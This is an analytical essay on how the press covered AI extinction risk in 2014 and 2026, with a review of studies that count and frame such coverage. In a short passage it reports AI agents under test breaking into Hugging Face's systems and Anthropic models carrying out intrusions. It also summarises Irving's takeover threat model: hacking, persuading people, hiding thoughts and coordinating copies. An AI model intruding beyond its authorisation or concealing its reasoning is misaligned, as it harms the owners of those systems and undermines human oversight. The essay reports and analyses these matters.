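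The *Journal* also called the view that AI will lead to human extinction "a fringe opinion among industry experts". That is a fair description of the view that extinction is certain or nearly so. It doesn't apply to Hubinger, who thinks extinction probably won't happen in the next decade but considers the chance far too high.

On Friday another Anthropic safety researcher, Joe Benton, resigned, and on Saturday 12 September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *They're Building Skynet!! #1879* (Cochrane, 2026) summarises the Associated Press report on the essay. Amodei argued that AI's abilities were advancing faster than safety work, and warned that without a slowdown a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside AI companies with the same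 access as employees. He also wanted an understanding with authoritarian governments, including China's, and exemptions from competition law so that rivals could agree on safety standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed in part.

On Tuesday reporters were covering a junior researcher's accusations against two companies, but by Saturday night they could report that the heads of those companies had more or less conceded that the industry was moving too fast. The proposals also gave reporters a remedy to write about, which the BBC's item on Hawking had lacked.

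### Insiders and incidents

Headline writers had relied on Hawking's fame in 2014, but in 2026 Coxon's obscurity helped attract readers. The Irish Times' *‘A lot of ’em can’t even spell AI’* (2026) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* headline that called him "The Anonymous Obscure Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic". Celebrities still appeared, but they were reacting to the story. The talk-show host Jimmy Kimmel asked why people were not taking the danger more seriously, and the singer Sheryl Crow asked how leaders could choose "their trillions over their own children".

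Insiders are better sources than celebrities on what AI companies are doing and what their staff believe, but it is less clear that they are good judges of whether humanity will survive. Coxon knew how to train models, but forecasting how governments, companies and machines will behave over ten years takes different skills. Lincoln Square's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* notes that the political scientist Ian Bremmer questioned Coxon's expertise almost at once. Hubinger was better placed because he works on controlling such systems, but his 10 per cent was a personal judgement, and he did not present it as a calculation.

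By 2026 reporters also had real events to describe, whereas in 2014 Hawking and his co-writers could only ask readers to imagine a machine doing what nobody had intended. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers. Anthropic had also disclosed intrusions by its own models.

These incidents support one part of the argument for extinction risk, that capable systems can do serious things their developers never authorised. They do not show that such a system would try to kill people or be able to. La Nación's *La impactante tapa de la revista Time* (2026) was careful to note that testers had deliberately switched off some protections in the tests involving Anthropic's models.

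Press coverage still referred to machines from films. Anthony Aguirre, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said everyone had now realised "that they're building Skynet", the network in the *Terminator* films.

### The newscasts of 14 September

*Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that when journalists asked President Donald Trump on 11 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was worried that America might fail to win at AI. On 14 September he wrote on his social network, Truth Social, that the warnings were a "hoax", a "scam" and a "SICK conspiracy".

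The three big American broadcasters all covered the dispute. Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), a column by the conservative media critic Tim Graham, quotes two of them. On NBC, Savannah Guthrie opened that morning's *Today* with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers were saying "humanity itself is at risk". When she asked Josh Tyrangiel of *The Atlantic* how worried people should be, he said "extremely worried".

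David Muir opened ABC's *World News Tonight* with Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", and added that three rival AI leaders nonetheless agreed on slowing down. Graham dates this to 15 September, but it probably aired on the 14th, because Bonilla (2026) complained about Muir's introduction in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* soon after 1 a.m. on the 15th. CBS reported that AI executives and Trump "disagree over doomsday warnings", according to the network's own summary in CBS News' *9/14*.

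Muir also wrongly attributed the estimate of more than 10 per cent to "a former AI researcher". Coxon had left, but the estimate came from Hubinger, a serving head of alignment science. The mistake made the warning sound weaker to viewers than it was.

Bonilla, writing for NewsBusters, a conservative monitor of the press, accused ABC and NBC of echoing "hysterical fears" and praised CBS for letting viewers decide for themselves. The broadcasters' own words only partly support him. NBC did open with alarm. But ABC's Muir led with the president's side of a disagreement, much as CBS did, and the main difference between them was the word "dire". CBS had not always been so restrained. In its summary of the newscast five days earlier, CBS News' *9/9*, it told viewers that insiders were warning that AI could "kill all humans".

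Politics may have influenced CBS. The Daily Beast's *Senator Shreds MAGA-Coded Anchor for Showcasing Trump's Lies* claims that the CBS newsroom became friendlier to Trump after a new owner put Bari Weiss in charge of it in October 2025. The Daily Beast is openly hostile to both Trump and Weiss, though, and CBS kept giving time to worried experts. In *AI risks* on 27 September, its correspondent Pogue (2026) interviewed Kokotajlo, Hinton and another researcher about the dangers, and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's AI programme, about whether to take them seriously. Three days later, in Houck's *We Are DOOMED* (2026), even NewsBusters accused CBS and ABC of a meltdown because a White House meeting on AI had produced no regulation.

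More people saw ABC's version. Fortune (2026) puts the nightly audience of the *CBS Evening News* in 2025 at 4.04 million, a little more than half of Muir's.

### How politics divided the coverage

On Fox News the main evening hosts sided with Trump, mostly by comparing worry about AI with earlier alarms. Jesse Watters asked viewers what they would have done if he had told them the world would end because of global warming, or unless they took a vaccine. "Same thing's happening here," he said. Laura Ingraham said the worry reminded her of "COVID hysteria". Sean Hannity listed climate predictions that he said had not come true. These quotations come from *Right-Wing Media Mock AI Concerns By Citing Climate 'Alarmism' And COVID 'Hysteria'*, an article in The National Memo by the liberal monitor Media Matters. They are good evidence of what each host said, but Media Matters chose them to discredit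 the hosts, so they show little about how typical the remarks were.

The comparison is a weak argument about AI. Media Matters replied that the warming climate scientists predicted has arrived, and even if those scientists had been wrong, that would be little evidence about whether a machine can escape human control. Will Cain, another Fox host, made a better point when he said that vested interests had used fear to set nuclear power back by half a century. Exaggerated fears do cause harm, which affects how much proof people should ask for before slowing AI down, but not how dangerous AI is.

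Media Matters described the hosts as following Trump's lead, but the comparison is older than his posts. By June, Dossier's *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* was calling AI doomerism a copy of "the climate template". Fox had not always been dismissive, either. A column that Fox News published before September, about an article on the dangers of AI, began "Be afraid. Be very afraid."

The right was divided over AI. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, appeared with the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders at an AI conference, where Sanders spoke at length about jobs, loneliness, schools and surveillance. A former editor on Bannon's programme told a Republican audience that data centres were incubators for "algorithmic immigrants". Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's words "scary as hell" but opposed a pause, arguing that China would not stop and that if there were going to be killer robots,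 he would rather they were American.

Some of the scorn came from the left. Wonkette's satirical article *AI Is Going To Kill Us All* (2026) called the warnings a moral panic about problems that technology executives "made up in their own heads", and suggested that someone who posts such things after four months in a job is having a breakdown. Bode, a critic of large technology companies, also emphasized the four months in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), but he mainly complained that the press's obsession with doomsday hid a deadlier problem, the collapse of America's public regulators. In Britain, Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* called extinction a story that the AI industry itself had imposed.

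These outlets agreed on most of the facts. None of them denied that Coxon had resigned, that Hubinger had given his estimate or that Amodei had asked for a slowdown. They disagreed about what the problem was, and so about the remedy. NBC presented AI as a technology that frightened its own makers. Trump and his supporters on Fox blamed a familiar group of alarmists, and wanted to ignore them and beat China. Ball and Wonkette blamed the companies, and Bode blamed the failure of regulation, so these left-wing sceptics had no reason to want AI companies left alone. A count of articles for and against the extinction warning would put Wonkette and Fox on the same side, although they blamed different people.

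A smaller group of reports included both believers and doubters. On 9 September *The Guardian* weighed the warnings, drawing on Russell, a former British defence secretary, and Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who thought that *Terminator* scenarios distracted from real issues. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic quoted by Science and Culture, told Anderson Cooper that AI was not going to kill all humans by 2030. Marcus accepted that many risks were real, but thought that constant attention to the end of the world had made matters worse. In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, the media columnist Hugh Linehan (2026) found that the coverage as a whole left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

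### Time's cover and what followed

On 15 September *Time* published its cover story, *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026), by Billy Perrigo with Harry Booth and Naomi Nix. The cover shows a chatbot window on an almost empty background, with the the question "How dangerous are you?" typed into it. The story starts with Coxon's resignation and moves on to other insiders. According to La Unión's *¿Qué tan peligrosa eres?*, one of them was Marcus Williams, who oversees the monitoring of AI agents at OpenAI. He put the risk of human extinction in the coming years at 70 per cent if governments did not regulate AI and the companies did not slow down together. He was arguing for regulation, not predicting that everyone would probably die whatever people did.

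The new cover looks like a change of heart, since *Time* had made the "architects of AI" its Person of the Year only nine months earlier. The magazine had decided to write more about AI before Coxon resigned. *Growing TIME's AI Coverage* (Jacobs and Altman, 2026), a memo its editors sent to staff on 31 August, announced a bigger newsletter and new correspondents, including Nix. Some of the extra coverage that autumn would probably have appeared even without September's news.

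The reaction to the *Time* cover was mixed. Mint's *Time Magazine's ‘AI Tipping Point’ cover sparks debate online* collected hostile comments from readers. One called the story "completely one sided", and another pointed out that *Time* had run an "AI doomer cover" three years before. *The Anti-AI Movement Just Got a TIME Cover* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, objected to undisclosed funding ties.

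The warnings continued after the first shock, though not all of them were about extinction. 444's *Bill Gates szerint egymilliárd ember halálát is okozhatja az AI* (2026) reports that Gates told NBC in late September that AI was powerful enough to cause events that kill a billion people. He was talking about people using AI with bad intentions, and a disaster on that scale need not be existential. But the article also mentioned the claim that AI could wipe out humanity within ten years, so Hungarian readers could easily have taken the two for one prediction.

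In early October *Time* ran an essay by Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. He put the chance that superintelligent AI would kill everyone at about 50 per cent, though he did not claim that this number was precise. He thought it would need only four skills to do so: hacking, persuading people, hiding its thoughts and coordinating many copies or agents. He wrote that AI companies already train their systems for very similar abilities. He called for a pause now because he expected experts to still be arguing about the basic questions when it was too late to change course.

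*Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of other outlets' stories, gave only the 50 per cent in its headline and put Irving's caveat in the text. It began "TIME is reporting", although TIME had published one man's opinion.

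## How often news coverage mentions existential risk

To measure how often news coverage mentions existential risk, researchers have to gather a large sample of articles about AI, regardless of what they say, and count those that mention extinction or loss of control. In the most direct count so far, about 7 per cent of the articles that reported some harm from AI between January 2022 and October 2024 mentioned existential risk. Lost jobs, deception and privacy all came up more often.

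That figure requires some caution because the studies use different lists of risks and define a mention differently, and the more recent ones use software for most of the sorting.

### Newspapers before ChatGPT

The longest count, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz, 2017), covers thirty years of the *New York Times*. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) summarises Fast and Horvitz's result as an optimistic view overall, with growing concern in the later years about various negative effects. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) lists loss of control, war and the singularity among the dangers that Fast and Horvitz and three other teams found in the news. These worries were therefore in print well before ChatGPT, but a trend in tone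 does not show how many articles mentioned extinction.

Chuan and colleagues counted topics directly, and in more newspapers. They searched *USA Today*, the *New York Times*, the *Los Angeles Times*, the *New York Post* and the *Washington Post* for articles containing the words "artificial intelligence", from January 2009 to 16 September 2018. They drew a sample of 399 articles from the results, representing each newspaper and each year in proportion to its output. Three graduate students coded the sample by hand, after a trial on 40 articles in which their average agreement score was 0.8 out of 1.

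Threats were the main topic of 34 articles, or 8.5 per cent. The most common main topics were business and the economy, with 143 articles, and science and technology, with 96. "Threats" is a broad heading, so probably fewer than 34 articles were about human extinction. But an article mainly about business could still mention extinction. The students also recorded every type of risk that an article discussed, most often the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and privacy.

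The students also rated how specifically each article discussed a risk. Threats to human existence, unforeseeable risks and the "runaway train" scored relatively low, while misuse and lost jobs scored higher. The BBC's 2014 report of Stephen Hawking's warning would have fitted this pattern.

The sample is narrower than its dates and list of newspapers suggest. About five in six articles come from 2016 to 2018, because the newspapers had published little about AI before then. Most of the articles the search found came from the *New York Times*. The *New York Post* supplied only 14 in nearly ten years, so the result provides almost no evidence about tabloids.

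### Twenty-seven countries, 2022 to 2024

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) reports a far larger count. The researchers used GDELT, a database of online news from around the world, to find English-language articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 terms, such as "chatbot", "deepfake" and "facial recognition". They kept only articles from national news outlets whose political leaning the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated. Because of paywalls and dead links, they could download only 42,853 of these articles, about a quarter. The downloaded articles came from 168 outlets in 27 countries, and 43 per cent were from American outlets.

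GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, identified mentions of negative effects of AI in 16,312 of the articles. Existential risk appeared in 7.24 per cent of these, or about 1,180 articles, making it the fifth most common of the six categories analysed, ahead of only environmental risk. Societal risks, which include lost jobs, deception and election interference, appeared in about half of the articles.

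Existential risk's rank of fifth out of six depends heavily on which categories the researchers used. They began with twelve and dropped six because GPT-4o too often failed to recognise them. Existential risk ranked ninth out of twelve by the number of harms reported, with some articles reporting more than one harm.

| Category of risk | Harms reported | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
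| Societal | 14,824 | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 9,169 | 32.9% |
| System and operational | 6,766 | dropped |
| Cognitive (such as over-reliance on AI) | 3,345 | 14.2% |
| AI governance | 2,926 | dropped |
| Information (such as false answers) | 2,464 | dropped |
| Content safety (such as hate speech) | 2,353 | 8.3% |
| Usability | 1,720 | dropped |
| **Existential** | **1,647** | **7.2%** |
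| Ethical | 1,107 | dropped |
| Environmental | 560 | 1.9% |
| Structure and power | 466 | dropped |

The largest categories are large partly because they combine many kinds of harm. Societal risks cover six, from unemployment to defamation, while existential risk is a category by itself. Two of the researchers hand-labelled a random sample of 1,060 reported harms, using 30 narrower kinds. Existential risk came eighth in that sample, with 38 cases, one more than discrimination and bias. GPT-4o's labels for the whole collection ranked discrimination higher, at 13 per cent of articles. Existential risk therefore appears middling rather than minor when harms are divided into narrower kinds.

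Regional differences were modest. Existential risk appeared in 9.0 per cent of European articles and 6.7 per cent of North American ones, and it was rarest in Africa. The share was much higher, at 23.1 per cent, in right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but those outlets contributed very few articles. The percentages that Allaham and colleagues give for them would fit a total of 13 articles, in which case three mentioned existential risk.

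### How a language model labels an article

Suppose a newspaper reports that a hospital has bought an AI system to read X-rays. The system has missed some tumours, and near the end of the article a radiologist mentions her fear that AI will one day wipe out humanity. In the 27-country study, GPT-4o would process this article in three steps:

1. It reads the whole text and answers yes or no to the question of whether the article describes at least one effect of an AI system.
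2. If the answer is yes, it writes a one-sentence summary of each negative effect. Here it should write one sentence about missed tumours and another about the end of humanity.
3. It gives each sentence one label from a fixed list. The tumours would probably get the label for poor performance, and the radiologist's fear the label for existential threats.

The article would then count as reporting existential risk, just as Yudkowsky's essay in *Time* would. The 7 per cent is therefore the share of articles that mention existential risk at least once, and the share mainly about it must be smaller.

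Allaham and colleagues tested the third step against their own labels for the 1,060 harms. GPT-4o identified 36 of the 38 harms they had labelled existential, but it also gave that label to about 12 others, so roughly a quarter of its existential labels were wrong. If it made errors at the same rate throughout the collection, the true share of articles would be nearer 6 per cent than 7.

GPT-4o was much worse at identifying sentences that described no harm. The researchers found 97 such sentences in the sample, and the model identified only about five. It labelled most of the others as some kind of risk, which inflates the overall count of harms.

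The instructions in the researchers' appendix also mistakenly define existential threats with the wording for ethical risks, which covers unequal access to AI, fairness and transparency. The correct definition, the potential extinction of humanity or collapse of civilisation, appears only in a separate list. If GPT-4o received the instructions as printed, it must have relied on the label's name. Its score on the 38 cases suggests that the mistake did little damage, but the mistake makes borderline cases harder to interpret.

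The earlier steps can go wrong too. The definition in the first step refers to something that "affects" people, so GPT-4o might answer no for an article entirely about a hypothetical future catastrophe. The study would then miss the kind of article it most needs to count. It could also wrongly count articles that ridicule the fear of extinction, because a summary of the harms in such an article may mention the fear but leave out the ridicule. A one-sentence summary of Bill Gates's warning about a billion deaths could also wrongly get the existential label.

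### Left and right in the United States

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) also compared six countries more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They analysed 12,385 articles that reported harms, again from January 2022 to October 2024, from 105 outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They again used GPT-4o to label the articles, this time with categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 published classifications of AI risks into seven broad groups.

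Existential risk is not one of the seven groups. The closest is "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which ranged from 14.4 per cent of articles in Australia to 21.4 per cent in Israel, and appeared in 20.1 per cent in the United States. This group includes AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes, but also AI that is unreliable and AI whose decisions nobody can explain. An article about a car that fails to recognise a cyclist belongs in this group. An article about terrorists who use AI to develop a weapon belongs in another group, misuse, even if the weapon could kill everyone.

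The American figure therefore doesn't show that a fifth of articles on AI's harms are about losing control of it. The 27-country study, which did have a category for existential risk, found it in only a third as many North American articles. GPT-4o made no errors on the safety group in a test with 300 hand-labelled harms, but this shows only that it was good at recognising the broad group.

The comparison of left-wing and right-wing coverage uses 7,983 articles from 69 American outlets. Right-wing outlets reported misuse in 43.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 36.2 per cent for left-wing outlets, and discrimination or toxic content in 36.1 per cent, compared with 24.9 per cent. Left-wing outlets paid more attention to socioeconomic and environmental harm, reporting it in 36.7 per cent of their articles, compared with 25.7 per cent for right-wing outlets. Articles in the same category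 could make opposite complaints. Under misuse, right-wing outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread far-right propaganda.

When left-wing outlets covered AI safety, they tended to describe systems that work badly, such as a chatbot with "crude guardrails". Right-wing outlets focused on dangerous abilities, including the possibility that AI would annihilate humankind or escape human control. In the 27-country study, existential risk also appeared more often in articles from right-wing outlets (9.1 per cent) than in those from left-wing ones (6.8 per cent).

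This may be surprising, since Fox News hosts mocked the warnings of September 2026. The American right may have changed its position after Donald Trump called the warnings a hoax. The earlier figures also don't show that right-wing outlets believed in the danger, because a mention can be scornful. NewsBusters, which accused television networks of hysteria about AI in 2026, supplied 116 of the American articles, roughly a quarter of those from right-wing outlets. If one of its articles scoffed at somebody's fear of extinction, GPT-4o could still have recorded the fear as a reported risk.

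### When the number rises and the share does not

The number of articles that mention existential risk can rise while their share of AI coverage falls, so a critic who complains that the press is publishing far more doom and an editor who replies that doom is a smaller part of the coverage can both be right. Suppose that newspapers publish 1,000 articles about AI in one year, and 20 of them mention existential risk. The next year, after a popular new chatbot appears, they publish 6,000, and 60 mention it. The number of articles mentioning existential risk has tripled, but their share has halved, from 2 per cent to 1 per cent.

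The number of articles that mention existential risk is a better guide than their share of AI coverage to whether coverage could make the risk more salient to the general public. Someone who reads whatever is on the front page will probably come across existential risk more often in the second year, because more of the news is about AI, while someone who reads ten articles about AI every week will come across it less often. The share is more informative about how journalists frame AI.

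Something similar happened when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 popular news sites without paywalls, including the BBC, CNN, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. The articles covered the six months before the release and the six months after it. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. Articles that mentioned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of human tasks as well as people can, rose from 15 in the first six months to 100 in the second, but their share stayed at about 1.9 per cent. General intelligence is a different subject from extinction, but it is the closest one they counted separately.

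The increase in the number of articles may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers found the articles through Google and note signs that it favours recent pages, but they doubt that this seriously distorts their sample. The share is less likely to be distorted, because Google would have to favour recent articles about general intelligence in particular.

In the 27-country study, the share of articles mentioning existential risk depends heavily on which total is used, even without any change over time. The study's roughly 1,180 such articles are 7.2 per cent of the articles that reported harms, but 2.8 per cent of all the AI articles the researchers downloaded. A writer could make the press look obsessed with existential risk or complacent about it by choosing which figure to cite.

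### More warnings after ChatGPT

After the release, the proportion of articles with some language of danger rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. There were also many more articles overall, so the number with such language rose from about 300 to about 2,260.

To measure this, Ryazanov and colleagues used software that identifies semantic frames. A semantic frame is a stock situation with roles to fill, a narrower idea than a frame in Entman's sense. The Warning situation, for instance, has a speaker and a topic. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the software marks "warning" as the word that evokes the situation and "artists" as the speaker. The researchers ran it on all 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI and chose 19 situations connected with danger, including Weapon, Theft, Arrest and Catastrophe. An article counted if any of its sentences evoked one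 of these situations.

This method counts many sentences that have nothing to do with extinction. The question about artists counts as danger, and so would a report that AI had helped police arrest a thief. The method can also miss real cases, because the software examined only sentences that named AI. If an article introduced AI in one sentence and continued "It could kill us all" in the next, the second sentence would not count.

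The researchers therefore read 400 of the danger sentences themselves, half from each period. AI was the source of the danger in about a third of the sentences from before ChatGPT and about two thirds of those from after. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud and cheating in exams. But broad or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent of the sentences according to one reader and from 16 to 30.5 per cent according to the other. This group would often include warnings of extinction, but also passing references to "the risks of AI".

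Warning grew faster than any other situation in the danger group, tripling its share of the language about AI. ChatGPT may not explain all of this increase. The second period ended on 31 May 2023, so it included the open letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction, which reporters could hardly have covered without using the word "warn". The study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the campaigners and scientists who spoke out after its release, and its authors do not claim to have established a cause.

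### Whether doom dominates the news

Doomsday stories did not crowd out everything else in ordinary coverage up to October 2024, although critics often complain that they do. Economic harm appeared in about a quarter of the articles that reported any harm, more than three times as many as existential risk. Even if GPT-4o had missed half of the articles on existential risk, the true share would be about 14 per cent, still far below the share for societal risks. Allaham and colleagues similarly call existential risk a "small but not entirely insignificant part" of the coverage.

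The counts are weaker evidence against a more careful version of the complaint, because they give a cover story in *Time* the same weight as a column that hardly anyone read. McCombs and Shaw separated major news items from minor ones in 1968. If warnings of extinction are more likely than other AI stories to lead a newscast or a front page, they could make up far more than 7 per cent of the AI news people see. A headline may also be about doom when most of the article is not, as happened with the *New York Times* report on Asilomar.

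An average over nearly three years can also hide short periods when the subject dominated coverage. A reader might have seen the extinction statement in every newspaper she opened at the end of May 2023, then almost nothing about it by August. The 27-country study gives a single figure for the whole period, so it cannot show whether there was such a peak. It also covers only English-language articles that the researchers could download, and some of the outlets that cover AI most closely have paywalls.

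A count also can't settle whether 7 per cent is too much. Someone who thinks AI has a one in ten chance of killing everyone within a decade will probably find that figure absurdly low, while someone who thinks the idea is science fiction may find even 1 per cent too high. The distraction hypothesis is a separate question too, because a few vivid stories could conceivably distract readers and a large number might not.

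All five counts end by October 2024, so they predate the largest wave of coverage, in September 2026. The number of articles that mention extinction almost certainly rose that month, when Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's essay were major news. Their share of AI coverage is harder to guess, because newspapers were also covering new models, the attack on Hugging Face and the politics of regulation. A new count would need to report both the number and the share week by week, and separate articles that endorse the warnings from those that mock them.

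## How the stories are framed and who is quoted

Counting mentions doesn't distinguish serious warnings from mockery, so researchers have also studied frames, tone and standing, which is the chance to speak in the news as someone whose view counts. Their results seem to conflict. Some researchers found that the press has oversold AI, some that it has frightened people about it, and others that it has covered AI rather soberly.

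### Pandora's box, the runaway train and Frankenstein's monster

Journalists who write about AI destroying humanity often use frames that researchers had already found in coverage of nuclear power and biotechnology. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) collects the names that others had given these frames, including Pandora's box, the runaway train and Frankenstein's monster.

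Each metaphor for AI suggests a different cause and remedy. If AI is Pandora's box, the mistake is to open it, and the remedy is to leave some knowledge alone, as Bill Joy wanted in 2000. If it is a runaway train, it is already moving and needs a brake, such as the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute asked for in 2023. If it is Frankenstein's monster, the blame falls on its maker, since the monster turns on the man who made and abandoned it.

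None of these fits the argument for friendly AI very well, because the machine in Yudkowsky's example isn't hostile to anyone and is solving the Riemann hypothesis as it was asked to. King Midas is not on the list but is a closer match, since he wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

Zai and colleagues merged the old frames into one called "boon and bane". It has a euphoric side, where AI is a cure for everything, and an apocalyptic side, where AI escapes control, rises above humans or destroys them. Their other five frames are progress, economic consequences, scientific and technical uncertainty, ethics and morality, and public accountability, which covers calls for regulation. An article can contain several frames. For example, an article quoting a scientist who says that AI might kill everyone and that governments should therefore regulate it contains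 both "boon and bane" and public accountability.

Eleven coders looked for these frames in a quality newspaper and a tabloid from each of Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Of the 2,594 articles from November 2020 to November 2022 that mentioned artificial intelligence, 1,588 offered some interpretation of it. Of the 6,841 frames the coders linked to a speaker, 277, or about 4 per cent, were apocalyptic, and nearly three times as many were euphoric. The progress frame was the most common, at more than a third, and mostly presented AI as a practical help.

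Zai and colleagues conclude that ethics was the rarest of the six frames, but their breakdown by speaker lists 588 ethical frames and only 301 about public accountability. If the breakdown is right, readers saw the public accountability frame least, although it was the most likely to contain a political remedy.

### A sober press before ChatGPT

America's leading newspapers also rarely mentioned existential risk. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles mainly about AI that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. The number was probably ten at most, because the paper's chart of drawbacks mentioned in at least 5 per cent of the articles doesn't include this threat. Another 9 per cent of articles mentioned unforeseen risks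 or a "run-away train".

By far the most common complaint, made in 53 per cent of the articles, was that AI did not work well enough. The *New York Times*, for example, looked back at IBM's Watson, which had fallen far short of the company's promises. Nine in ten articles focused on the present. The words "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and writers who used them tended to criticise the ideas as unrealistic. Among the exceptions, a writer in the *Washington Post* wondered whether people had "spawned something we cannot govern".

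Vicsek and colleagues also looked for hype, which they define as grandiose hopes combined with growing coverage. Few articles used grandiose language, and those that did usually limited it to a sentence or two connected with people who had a stake in the product. Language of disappointment was more common. Benefits outweighed drawbacks in 46 per cent of the articles, and the reverse was true in 37 per cent.

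That lead depends on the *Wall Street Journal*, which supplied nearly half the sample and was by far the most favourable of the three newspapers. Benefits dominated 58 per cent of its articles, compared with 38 per cent in the *New York Times* and 29 per cent in the *Washington Post*. If each newspaper counted equally, the lead would shrink to about 42 per cent against 40.

Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, covered a longer period, using software to analyse 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in *The Guardian*, *Wired*, the *New York Times* and the technology site *Gizmodo*. The software grouped articles that shared distinctive words, and the researchers named each of the 14 groups after its top ten words. One group's words included "car", "driving" and "vehicle". Articles in a group share a subject but may take opposite views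 of it, so these frames are closer to topics than to frames in Entman's sense. The largest group, with 691 articles, was about robots in culture, and its typical words included "fiction" and "novel".

Nguyen and Hekman found that coverage became more critical over the decade. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of four risks: biased data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and disinformation. Nguyen and Hekman did not include existential risk, so the growing criticism is not evidence of growing alarm about extinction. An article in which Stephen Hawking predicted the end of the human race would have counted as mentioning no risk unless it also mentioned something like privacy.

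### Who gets to speak

Zai and colleagues measured standing in two ways. The coders recorded who used each frame. Separately, software identified the people and organisations that were the grammatical subjects of sentences, and the researchers sorted these subjects into the same groups.

| Speaker | Share according to coders | Share according to software | Apocalyptic frames (coders) |
|---|---|---|---|
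| Journalists | 62.6% | 14.6% | 175 |
| Business | 13.4% | 18.6% | 21 |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 20.8% | 21 |
| Campaigners, other experts and citizens | 8.6% | 6–7% | 51 |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 32.8% | 3 |
| Military, police and courts | 0.7% | 6.2% | 6 |

The two methods' results differ most for politicians, whose share is ten times as high according to the software. Newspapers give politicians' names and titles, which makes them easy for a program to find, whereas reporters rarely name themselves when they explain or judge something. The software also could not distinguish a speaker from somebody the article only mentions, so it would count a minister who toured an AI laboratory and said nothing as a speaker.

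The software also had trouble with tone. Both methods found that progress was the most common frame, but the coders judged it mostly favourable and the software mostly unfavourable. The program inferred tone from combinations of words without accounting for context. An article about AI that finds deadly tumours sooner, for example, is full of grim words but is good news about AI. The coders' results are more trustworthy for standing and tone, although the coders did not always agree with each other. Their agreement on frames was 0.70, where 1 is perfect.

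The coders attributed most apocalyptic framing of AI before ChatGPT to journalists. Scientists used the apocalyptic frame only 21 times in two years. When they made sweeping claims about AI, whether euphoric or apocalyptic, more than four in five were euphoric. Among the larger groups, campaigners, other experts and citizens had the highest apocalyptic share, at 44 per cent of such claims.

Vicsek and colleagues counted how many of the 208 articles included each kind of source. People from business appeared in 155, experts without a company job in 134, politicians in 35, former company employees in 32 and activists in eight.

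The tone of an article was related to its sources. Benefits dominated in 71 per cent of articles that cited only people with a stake in the AI product described, but in only 12 per cent of those that cited nobody with a stake. University researchers often had a stake too, because they were describing systems they had built. The sources may not have caused the difference, since a reporter covering a product launch will naturally quote the people launching it, and the story would probably be positive whoever was quoted. Reporters could also raise doubts themselves. Among articles that cited only interested parties, the *New York Times* stressed costs in 38 per cent, compared with 7 per cent in the *Wall Street Journal*.

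Industry was also the largest group of sources in British coverage. Horváthová (2025), in *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, a master's thesis at the London School of Economics, cites a count of sources in coverage from the first eight months of 2018. A third came from industry, nearly twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Elon Musk appeared in 12 per cent of the articles.

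These studies sort speakers by employer, so none of them shows how often people who fear extinction were quoted compared with people who don't. Musk counts as business even when he is warning that AI could destroy humanity. In 2021 and 2022 the former employees included Timnit Gebru, who had helped lead Google's ethical AI team and lost her job in a dispute with the company. By 2026 the same category would have included Jacob Coxon, whose complaint was about extinction.

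### One AI that can do everything

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2022) argue in *What to expect when you're expecting robots* that British coverage has also encouraged readers to expect a great deal from AI. They argue that news outlets shape expectations by choosing sources and offering comparisons, and they call the result "pseudo-artificial general intelligence". *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), a University of Málaga study of headlines, explains the term as a collection of technologies that can solve nearly any problem.

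Suppose a newspaper reports in separate stories that AI has found a new antibiotic, beaten a champion at a board game and learned to drive a lorry. These are three different programs, and none can do another's job. But because the headlines all use the word "AI", a reader may come to believe in a single machine that can do almost anything. That belief makes both a golden age and a takeover easier to imagine.

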